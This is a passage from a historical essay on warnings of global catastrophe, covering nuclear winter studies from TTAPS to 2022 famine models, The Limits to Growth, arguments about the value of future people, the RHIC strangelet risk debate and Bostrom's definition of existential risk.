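5. The ground cools, because it keeps losing heat through the smoke while receiving less from the Sun. The middles of continents cool fastest, while the oceans cool slowly and by much less.
6. Crops fail. This doesn't take much cooling. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 1°C, and the next summer brought hard frosts to Europe and North America.
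7. People starve, including in countries far from the war, as stored food runs out and exporters stop selling.

The fourth step follows the same kind of formula as ultraviolet light passing through ozone:

share of sunlight getting through = e^(−aM)

where M is the number of grams of smoke above each square metre of ground and a is the area that one gram blocks. If a war put 200 million tonnes of smoke over the middle half of the northern hemisphere, there would be about 1.6 grams above each square metre. If each gram blocked 3 square metres, a reasonable figure for fairly sooty smoke, less than 1 per cent of the sunlight would get through. With half as much smoke about 10 per cent would, and with a tenth as much about 62 per cent. Whether a war would bring darkness or only haze therefore depends on how much smoke stays up.

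### The TTAPS study

The scientists who first calculated how much a nuclear war could cool the Earth had learned the method by studying Mars. When Mariner 9 reached the planet in late 1971, a dust storm covered all of it. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the upper air and left the ground unusually cold. The astronomer Carl Sagan and two NASA scientists, Brian Toon and James Pollack, later applied the same physics to volcanic dust on Earth. They calculated that a large eruption would cool the world by a fraction of a degree, which matched the measurements. Members of the group had also studied asteroid impacts, according to Physics Today. Richard Turco, an expert on the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman joined them to work on nuclear war. Turco coined the term "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

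Turco, Toon and colleagues published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* on 23 December 1983. The study is known as TTAPS, after the authors' initials. They simulated several dozen wars, and Sagan (1983) described five of them in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*.

| War | Explosions | Share of yield used on cities or industry | What darkens the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
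| 5,000 megatons (baseline) | 10,400 | 20 per cent | Smoke and dust |
| 3,000 megatons, military targets | 2,250 | None | Dust |
| 100 megatons, cities | 1,000 | All | Smoke |
| 5,000 megatons, military targets, "severe" | 700 | None | Dust |
| 10,000 megatons, "severe" | 16,160 | 15 per cent | Smoke and dust |

The "severe" cases use more pessimistic values for uncertain quantities such as the amount of fine dust. In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities and 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn. By Sagan's figures for the fuel per square centimetre and the share of it that becomes smoke, the inner cities produce about 13 million tonnes of smoke and the suburbs about 124 million. Forest fires bring the total to about 225 million tonnes.

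The model was one-dimensional, so it calculated how smoke, light and heat move up and down but not sideways. It used annual average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately, so it could not simulate wind carrying warm sea air over a cold continent.

In the baseline case, sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. Land temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell from a yearly average of about 13°C to −25°C and stayed below freezing for months, except near coasts. The 100-megaton war produced almost the same cold and darkness with less than 1 per cent of the world's nuclear arsenal. Sagan wrote that roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to start a nuclear winter. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so he argued that they should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of that.

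The threshold for nuclear winter was one of the weaker parts of the work. The formula for sunlight has no sudden step. Martin points out that the 100-megaton scenario assumes fires in a great many cities of just the right size, whereas the same yield used on realistic military targets would burn few cities and cause little cooling. Later researchers dropped or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold.

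### What the biologists and Sagan wrote about extinction

The same issue of *Science* carried a companion paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (Ehrlich, Harwell and colleagues, 1983). Paul Ehrlich led the group of twenty authors, which included Sagan. The paper drew on a meeting of about 40 biologists in April 1983. Its abstract warns that the human population could fall to prehistoric levels or lower, and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded".

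In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan quoted a longer summary of the biologists' findings. The biologists thought that "eventually there might be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere". They also thought almost any realistic war between the superpowers would probably cause an extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs, in which case "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded". They had no model of living things that could support their claim about a dinosaur-scale extinction, which was much bolder than their cautious statement about humans.

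In *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the Sunday newspaper supplement *Parade*, Sagan (1983) gave the general public a stronger warning: "there seems to be a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". In *Foreign Affairs*, he contrasted the deaths of several hundred million people with "the death of every person on Earth (as now seems possible)". He thought the difference was far greater than the number of people alive suggested. Assuming a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and another 10 million years for the species, he estimated that some 500 trillion people were still to come. By that count, extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

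Sagan had opened the *Foreign Affairs* article by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. The extinction claim didn't meet that standard. Martin's objections to the biologists' paper are hard to answer. The paper relied mainly on the 10,000-megaton "severe" war rather than the baseline, and applied temperatures calculated for land to the whole globe. It listed many hazards without explaining how they would kill everyone, and raised human extinction in the summary and conclusion but didn't discuss it in the body. It also left out obvious ways to cope, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to livestock.

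Martin offers Tasmania as a counterexample, because humanity would die out only if everyone in places like it died too. Tasmania is an island in the southern hemisphere, so it would cool less than most places. It has hydroelectric power for heating, a small population, and many sheep to eat if a harvest failed.

Ehrlich and his colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They wrote that decision-makers ought to know about the wars most likely to cause long-term harm. That is a good reason to study the worst case. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also done so with nitrogen, but they used pessimistic assumptions to argue that a disaster wouldn't happen. When a disaster appears only under pessimistic assumptions, the calculation shows that it is possible but not how likely it is.

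### Publicity before publication

Sagan's *Parade* article appeared on 30 October 1983, and he and his colleagues presented their findings at a conference in Washington over the next two days. *Science* published the papers nearly eight weeks later. *Parade* had a circulation of about 30 million, and Martin estimates that the campaign cost at least many tens of thousands of dollars. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes a man named Porter, who thought the timing was lucky because reporters returning from the American invasion of Grenada, where the military had restricted coverage, needed something else to write about.

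The work on nuclear winter angered some scientists. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes George Rathjens of MIT calling it "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Rathjens knew the work well, and Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article thanks him, along with Teller, Bethe and many others, for discussing or reviewing an earlier version.

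Sagan could answer that nearly 100 scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting in April 1983, six months before the public heard of them. The Air Force sent scientists to four research centres in March 1984. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988) report in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* that researchers there agreed the calculations had been "very responsible" and had used middle values where data were missing. The calculations were respectable for a first attempt. Sagan's critics had a better case about how he presented them, since he wrote much more in *Parade* about extinction than about the limits of the one-dimensional model.

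Most people kept their existing opinions. Martin notes that Ehrlich had warned of environmental disaster for years, while John Maddox, the sceptical editor of *Nature*, had written against such warnings for about as long. According to Scouras and colleagues, President Reagan used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence, and Soviet officials used it to argue against American plans for a limited nuclear war. The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was one more reason to maintain deterrence.

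### Nuclear autumn

The next step was a three-dimensional model that included winds, seasons and oceans. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984) used one in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* and found that the middles of continents could still drop well below freezing within days, whatever the season. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, reported results from a better version in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, a 1986 *Foreign Affairs* article. In the new model, summer cooling under the smoke averaged roughly 10 to 15°C and lasted weeks rather than many months. This was less severe than earlier estimates because air brought heat from the oceans and rain removed more of the smoke. Thompson and Schneider thought the effect was closer to a nuclear autumn, and that the original apocalyptic conclusions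 were extremely improbable.

Thompson and Schneider did not think their results made nuclear war safe. A drop of 10°C in July would ruin harvests across the northern hemisphere, and they objected when people treated their work as a refutation of nuclear winter. But their results undermined the claim that nuclear winter could cause human extinction, which depended on cold and darkness far more severe than it takes to ruin crops.

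By 1990 the TTAPS group expected average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C over land in northern mid-latitudes, and up to 35°C in some places. They described their original prediction as average cooling of 10 to 25°C, which made the change look small. But in 1983 Sagan had described a 40°C drop in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that wind from the oceans might reduce it to 30°C, then ignored that correction for the rest of the article.

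Estimates of the smoke had changed more than estimates of the cooling. In some categories, such as timber in buildings, cities contained only a third to a half as much fuel as the earliest studies had assumed. But each tonne of fuel would produce five or six times as much soot as those studies had assumed, and rain would initially wash out less of it. These changes largely cancelled out, partly by luck, since there had been no reason to expect the errors to offset each other.

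The amount of soot that stays up depends on several quantities multiplied together:

soot aloft = fuel in the area × share burned × soot per tonne burned × share that rain doesn't remove

If each of the four factors is twice as high as it should be, their product is 16 times too high. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (*Nature*, 1986) pointed out that the published values allowed either fairly minor or massive effects on the climate. According to the National Academies, another study found that fires at targets outside cities would have only a tenth to a hundredth of the fuel earlier researchers had assumed. That left burning cities as the main source of soot, so the outcome depends heavily on what the attackers target.

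### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned in January that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke turned day into night near the wells and cooled the Persian Gulf region by several degrees, but most of it stayed below about 6 kilometres and fell out within days or weeks. Asian harvests were unaffected. Sagan later admitted in print that he had been wrong.

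Critics of the nuclear winter theory have cited the Kuwait oil fires ever since. Sagan had misjudged their effects, and the fires showed that black smoke doesn't always lift itself into the stratosphere. But they were a poor test of what burning cities would do. The wells were scattered across a desert and burned for months, so they never formed a firestorm. They gave off only a few thousand tonnes of soot a day, whereas the modelled wars put tens of millions of tonnes into the air within days.

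Forest fires have since provided better evidence that soot can rise by itself. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia sent about 300,000 tonnes of smoke to a height of 12 kilometres. Sunlight heated the soot in the smoke, and within two months part of the cloud had risen to 23 kilometres. The smoke came from burning trees and contained little soot, so it is still uncertain how much soot from a burning city would reach that height.

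### How much soot would rise

Research almost stopped after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon and their colleagues used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper air, and found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C for several years and rainfall would drop by 10 per cent. For a war between the United States and Russia, they assumed 150 million tonnes of soot and found that the world would cool by 7 to 8°C and rainfall would drop by 45 per cent. The new models showed the cold lasting for years because so much of the soot reached the stratosphere, whereas the models of the 1980s had mostly covered only weeks or months.

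In 2018 a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos disputed the earlier findings about the smaller war. The team used the same number of bombs and the same climate model as one of the earlier studies, but simulated the fires in detail instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that the simulated fire was very unlike one in a crowded Indian or Pakistani city, where there is more to burn and a firestorm is more likely.

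The Lawrence Livermore laboratory then did its own study. Scouras and colleagues report that the soot rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos study, but that the effects ended sooner than Robock's group had found. The Livermore researchers also varied the amount of fuel, which affects how high the smoke rises. Nobody has surveyed the likely targets well enough to determine which simulated fire is more realistic.

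In June 2025 a National Academies committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* at Congress's request. The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, ranging from a single explosion to 2,000 warheads. It thought that countries would probably use about half of their arsenals rather than all of them, and that many older studies had assumed far more and larger warheads than now exist. It found the greatest uncertainties at the start and end of the causal chain, in how cities burn and how people would respond. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists remain divided.

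The committee did no modelling and didn't predict the outcome of any of its four war scenarios, so its report can't settle whether Los Alamos or Robock's group is right. It left out fallout because that was not part of its task. It recommended that several groups simulate the same wars with different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. Comparing climate models would help with the later steps of the chain, but it wouldn't determine how much soot leaves a burning city.

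### Famine

The best-known estimate of deaths from hunger appeared in *Nature Food* in August 2022. Lili Xia of Rutgers, working with Robock, Toon and others, put the cooling from different amounts of soot into models of crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade in food stopped.

| Soot in the upper air | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
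|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The largest war that the National Academies considered, with 2,000 warheads, would probably fall between the last two rows of the table if the attackers aimed at the same kinds of targets. In the worst case, the world's farms and fisheries would produce about 90 per cent fewer calories three or four years after the war.

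Xia and her colleagues assumed, rather than predicted, that cities would burn and release a chosen amount of soot, so their results don't show how much soot would rise. They also assumed that people would adapt very little. Governments might have most livestock slaughtered and give the feed to people, plant hardier crops, or keep some trade going, and any of these would save lives. But the model leaves out fallout, extra ultraviolet light, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make things worse. Japan imports most of its food, and many people there would starve without trade even if the sky stayed clear.

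The United Nations has set up an independent panel of 21 experts to review the effects of nuclear war. The panel met in Geneva in September 2026. It will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). According to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), researchers at a June 2026 meeting said that some high-soot scenarios would cool the world by more than the last ice age did. They also worried about how quickly supply chains would break down.

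Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb and is a member of the UN panel on nuclear war, has said he hopes the panel will show that such a war "would annihilate the human race" (Jiji Press, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*). The studies the panel is reviewing don't support that claim.

### Billions of deaths and the last survivors

Billions of people could plausibly die if the United States and Russia burned hundreds of each other's cities. Disputes over soot make this outcome uncertain but not remote, since the attacks would kill hundreds of millions and the loss of trade would starve many more. The evidence that a small war would cause a worldwide famine is weaker. If Los Alamos is right about how the fires would behave, 100 bombs on India and Pakistan would kill tens of millions without causing such a famine.

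No published climate or crop model shows everyone dying. In Xia's worst case, about a billion people would still have food after two years. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for the UN panel, reports that temperatures would be lowest two to three years after the war and that crops would begin to recover as the soot fell out of the atmosphere. People lived through the last ice age with stone tools, although the cold came on slowly enough for them to move and adapt.

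The comparison with the dinosaurs is also weaker than it seemed in 1983. In 2017 Charles Bardeen and colleagues modelled the aftermath of the asteroid impact using 15 billion tonnes of soot, 100 times as much as in the worst nuclear case. Birds and small mammals survived the actual impact without storing food or planning ahead.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* calls the argument about whether any humans would survive "unwinnable", because only a war could settle it. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on the 2007 studies, estimated in 2012 that if a war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air, the chance of nobody surviving would be between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. His estimate was a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation.

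In 2022, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, judged that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably feed their own people even after a severe nuclear winter. New Zealand exports several times as much food as its people eat, but it imports all its refined fuel and most of its machinery, so its farmers would have to manage with much less of both.

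## How separate warnings became one field of study

### Why the warnings stayed apart

Some scientists gave more than one of these warnings. Crutzen warned about ozone and later about smoke, Ehrlich about plankton and later nuclear winter, and Szilard about the chain reaction and later the cobalt bomb. But for about forty years hardly anyone studied the dangers side by side, and each group of specialists started largely from scratch.

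Most early researchers studied one cause at a time. They picked a trigger, such as nuclear war, and traced its effects through burning cities and soot to famine. Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical term for the study of causes. It suits specialists, since Johnston could work out what nitrogen oxides do to ozone without knowing anything about bacteria. But it also meant that nobody was responsible for working out which danger was worst, or what would happen if two struck together.

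The results were hard to compare. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reported a safety factor, Reines a number of bombs, Johnston a percentage of ozone and Sagan a fall in temperature. None of these figures can be converted into a probability of human extinction. The terms varied too, from Conant's "genocide" to the "universal death" of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Much of the early work on bombs was secret, and the subject had no dedicated journal. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* covered many dangers, but it was a magazine of debate rather than a research journal.

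Beard and Torres also think that concerned scientists tended to oppose measures for coping with a disaster, such as civil defence or famine relief. The scientists doubted that these would work and wanted science put to good uses in the first place. Revelle's group, which considered using reflecting particles, was an exception. Where this description is right, it helps explain why the early warnings contain so little about survivors, because whether anyone lives through a nuclear winter depends on food stores as well as the amount of soot.

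### Von Neumann and *The Limits to Growth*

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early attempt to identify what the dangers had in common. He had helped design the plutonium bomb and had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* published his essay "Can We Survive Technology?" in June 1955. He argued that people in earlier centuries could escape the strains of new technology by spreading into new territory. That was becoming harder, because machines now acted faster and over larger distances while the Earth stayed the same size. He discussed nuclear weapons, automation and deliberate control of the climate. He expected climate control within decades and thought it might tie nations' affairs together even more tightly than the threat of war did.

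In "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), von Neumann saw no point in banning dangerous technologies, because the useful ones rest on the same science. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence, but offered little practical guidance. He also didn't say whether the "we" of his title meant the species or its civilisation. But he shifted the question from whether a particular machine was safe to whether people could keep handling such machines as more were invented.

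*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was the first of these works based on a model. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Dennis Meadows, wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials. Their computer model, World3, simulated five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial output, food, pollution and the stock of non-renewable resources. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model, since more people have more children and more factories generate more money to build factories. Hunger, pollution and the rising cost of extracting scarce resources slow growth, but often after a delay, so growth can overshoot what the planet can support.

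In the standard run, industry spends more and more of its capital extracting poorer ores, until it can no longer replace factories as they wear out. Output and food per person fall in the first half of the twenty-first century, and population falls some decades later as death rates rise. When the group doubled the resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution ended it. Researchers studying minerals alone would have missed this and concluded that doubling the supply solved the problem.

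People often say the book predicted that the world would run out of gold or oil before 2000. The claim comes from a table showing how growth shortens the life of a reserve:

years left = ln(1 + r × s) / r

where s is how many years the reserve would last at the present rate of use and r is the yearly growth in use. Known copper reserves would last 36 years at a constant rate but only 21 if use grew by 4.6 per cent a year. Five times as much copper would last 48 years instead of 180. The table shows what growth does to a fixed stock, and the group knew that prospectors would find more.

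World3's standard run shows no collapse before 2000 and comes nowhere near extinction, since billions of people are still alive in 2100. In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the world had stayed fairly close to the standard run. That is weak support, because many rival forecasts also show growth for those decades. Economists had a better objection, that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce it gets expensive, and people use less of it or switch to something else.

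### From a catalogue of disasters to the value of the future

Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was, according to Beard and Torres, the first non-fiction book about possible existential catastrophes in general. Asimov, a biochemist and novelist, sorted disasters into five classes by how much they destroy. In the first, the whole universe becomes uninhabitable. In the second the Sun fails, and in the third the Earth does. In the fourth, humanity dies out while other life continues, and in the fifth, people survive but civilisation doesn't. Asimov offered no way of telling how likely any of these was, but his classes distinguish extinction from the collapse of civilisation, which the scientists who gave earlier warnings often hadn't done.

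Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which appeared in *The New Yorker* in 1982, was only about nuclear war, but it belongs here because Schell asked what would be bad about extinction besides the deaths. He called the loss of all the people who would never be born a second death. He admitted that nobody knew whether a war would end humanity, but argued that the possibility was morally the same as certainty, since nobody has a right to gamble with everything. His argument is a powerful reason not to fight a nuclear war but a poor general rule, because it would require the same response to a danger of one in a billion as to a danger of one in ten.

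The philosopher Derek Parfit put the point about future people more exactly at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. With the population of 1984, the first war would kill more than 4.7 billion people, and the second only about 48 million more. But civilisation is a few thousand years old, the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and after the first war the survivors could have most of civilisation's history ahead of them.

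Sagan had made much the same argument a year earlier, and Beard and Torres trace the idea to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who called extinction the "greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian standpoint. The conclusion depends on counting people who don't yet exist. Jan Narveson, then a utilitarian, responded to this way of thinking by arguing that utilitarians want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On his view, the second war is worse mainly because of the extra deaths.

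In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie surveyed the threats, including some that scientists had ignored, such as the philosophical view that it would be better if nobody existed. He put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. He also defended the *doomsday argument*, the physicist Brandon Carter's attempt to draw conclusions about extinction without examining any particular threat.

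Suppose that either 200 billion people or 100 trillion will ever live, and that the evidence about wars and diseases makes the larger number 99 per cent likely. If you treat yourself as a random member of the human race, your place in the order of births, around the 100 billionth, is 500 times as probable if the total is 200 billion, because the larger total has 500 times as many places. Bayes's rule then raises the odds of the smaller total from 1:99 to 500:99, which makes it about 83 per cent likely.

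The arithmetic is correct, but it's far from clear that people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all humans, past and future. One reply is that you are also more likely to exist if the human race is larger, which exactly cancels the effect. Beard and Torres report that researchers on existential risk widely accept such arguments and that outsiders are generally sceptical.

### The gold collider

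None of these writers had settled what chance of killing everyone would be small enough to accept. Physicists argued about that openly in 1999 and 2000, over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light.

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that it wouldn't, but he mentioned a different danger, the strangelet, and called a disaster of that sort "not plausible". According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about safety then multiplied in the press, and before the end of the month Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report. Wilczek was one of them. The panel finished by the end of September and found no reason for delay, according to *Agencies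 and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, "up" and "down". *Strange matter* would also contain a third, heavier kind, and in 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would make its charge positive. It might then capture electrons, turn negative again and absorb the next nucleus, and so on until it had consumed the planet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius. The scenario resembles Donahoe's for polywater, and Wilczek had compared strangelets to Vonnegut's ice-nine.

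The panel's main argument was theoretical. The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to matter, their stable charge would have to be negative, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The panel thought each was unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. One deliberately generous model gave a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would ever produce a negative strangelet of a typical size.

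Theories can be wrong, so both groups also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Hildebrand had asked why any ordinary water was left if polywater could spread. Piet Hut and Martin Rees made the same kind of argument in 1983 about the fear that a collider might tip empty space into a more stable state, creating a bubble that would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything in it. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have collided with each other about 10⁴⁷ times at energies like RHIC's over the history of the universe. RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. From these figures, the panel found that the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻²⁶, even after allowing for how rare gold is among cosmic rays.

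### How the bounds for strangelets worked

The same argument is weaker for strangelets. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But when a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, whatever comes out is also moving fast, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it could settle. At RHIC two beams meet head on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest. To allow for this, the panel assumed that only one in a million strangelets made on the Moon would survive, reduced the number of lunar collisions accordingly, and divided the number of RHIC collisions by the result.

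Dar and colleagues relied entirely on stars because they didn't trust evidence from the Moon. A head-on collision between two cosmic rays in space could make a slow strangelet, which would drift into the gas that forms stars and later consume one, causing an explosion like a supernova. If *p* is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, the average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A galaxy of 25 billion stars, formed over 10 billion years, would then lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and would have noticed if strangelets increased that number by half. So *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC's risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

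This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but fell apart within a few million years could do its damage at RHIC but would never reach a star.

At first, both groups presented their bounds alone as reassuring. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". They got this figure by dividing one by their yearly bound, so over 500 million years the bound would allow the Earth's destruction to be likely. The first version of the panel's report described a bound of roughly one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

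### Kent's objection

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought these comments were plainly wrong. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he listed ways the astronomical bounds might fail, but did not challenge the theoretical case. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he asked how useful the bounds would be if they held.

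Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get an expected number of deaths. The ten-year bound from supernovae gives 120. No government would allow a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and he argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. The table applies his method to the panel's revised bounds from the Moon. Each bound treats a different kind of lunar collision as equivalent to RHIC's.

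| Lunar collisions counted | Number that count | Upper bound for ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 | No useful limit |

Kent's article as first published doubled the bound behind the figure of 60,000, and he corrected it in 2015.

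Kent was careful to say that an upper bound isn't an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and it was zero if current theory is right. He argued that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead even if they knew the risk was that high. He later guessed at how the panel had made its mistake. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have produced many thousands and would almost certainly not have survived. But if RHIC's chance were exactly at the bound, the Moon would have produced one on average, with a 37 per cent chance of producing none. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk at RHIC much more firmly than a small one.

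Kent looked to British rules on nuclear waste for a standard. They treat a risk of killing about five people as too high if it exceeds one in a million a year. The same standard applied to 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the roughly 10¹⁷ people who could live in the future also count, the limit falls to 10⁻²². Kent thought neither he nor the physicists should decide the acceptable risk alone. He wanted society to agree on limits before anyone built the machine, with the participation of experts who had no stake in the experiment.

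Alvaro de Rújula, who derived the supernova bound with two colleagues, told *New Scientist* that multiplying a bound by the world's population was "absurd". He gave no better way to decide what was small enough. Other physicists proposed an "asteroid test", by which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance of extinction by asteroid, around one in a billion a year. Kent answered that the fact that everyone dies of something doesn't excuse a factory that kills a few more people. The strongest objection to Kent is that research has benefits, and the chance of a discovery that saves many lives may be greater than 10⁻¹⁵. He accepted that in part, but it is an argument that the risk is worth taking, and Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible.

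The panel withdrew its reassuring phrases after Kent's criticism. In the revised version, Jaffe and colleagues say they don't try to decide what limit is acceptable, and they base their argument on theory. The theoretical argument was always the better one, but by Kent's account the government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that first version.

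### When the argument itself may be wrong

Relying on theory raises the question of how far to trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and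 one in a hundred papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They count about 30 steps in the argument from supernovae, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing.

In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that the universe is safe. They corrected for this using the time at which the Earth formed, and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

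Bethe's claim that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" sets the first part of the formula to zero but leaves the second unchanged. Very small estimates have the same problem, because nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its newer collider would cause a black-hole disaster. His published work with Steven Giddings was more persuasive than this number, because each later argument addressed the possibility that the earlier ones were wrong. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge and so be detectable in nature, and that if both arguments failed, such black holes would already have destroyed old dense stars.

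The formula's weakness is that it depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has an idea what that chance is, and their figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. Jaffe and colleagues had already pointed out that finding a flaw in the evidence from cosmic rays doesn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely to exist. The formula gives good reason to distrust a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ and to ask for independent arguments, but it can't supply the true figure.

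RHIC collided its first gold nuclei in 2000 and delivered its last beams in February 2026 (Dunlop and Fischer, *The many lives of RHIC*, 2026). It made more than 300 trillion collisions, many of them between protons (WSHU, *Brookhaven National Laboratory's collider goes out with a bang*, 2026).

### Bostrom's definition and Rees's odds

Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) gave the subject its name, and Beard and Torres date the field from it. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also listed the threats together and gave a reason to treat them as a class. People learn to manage most dangers by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the first error.

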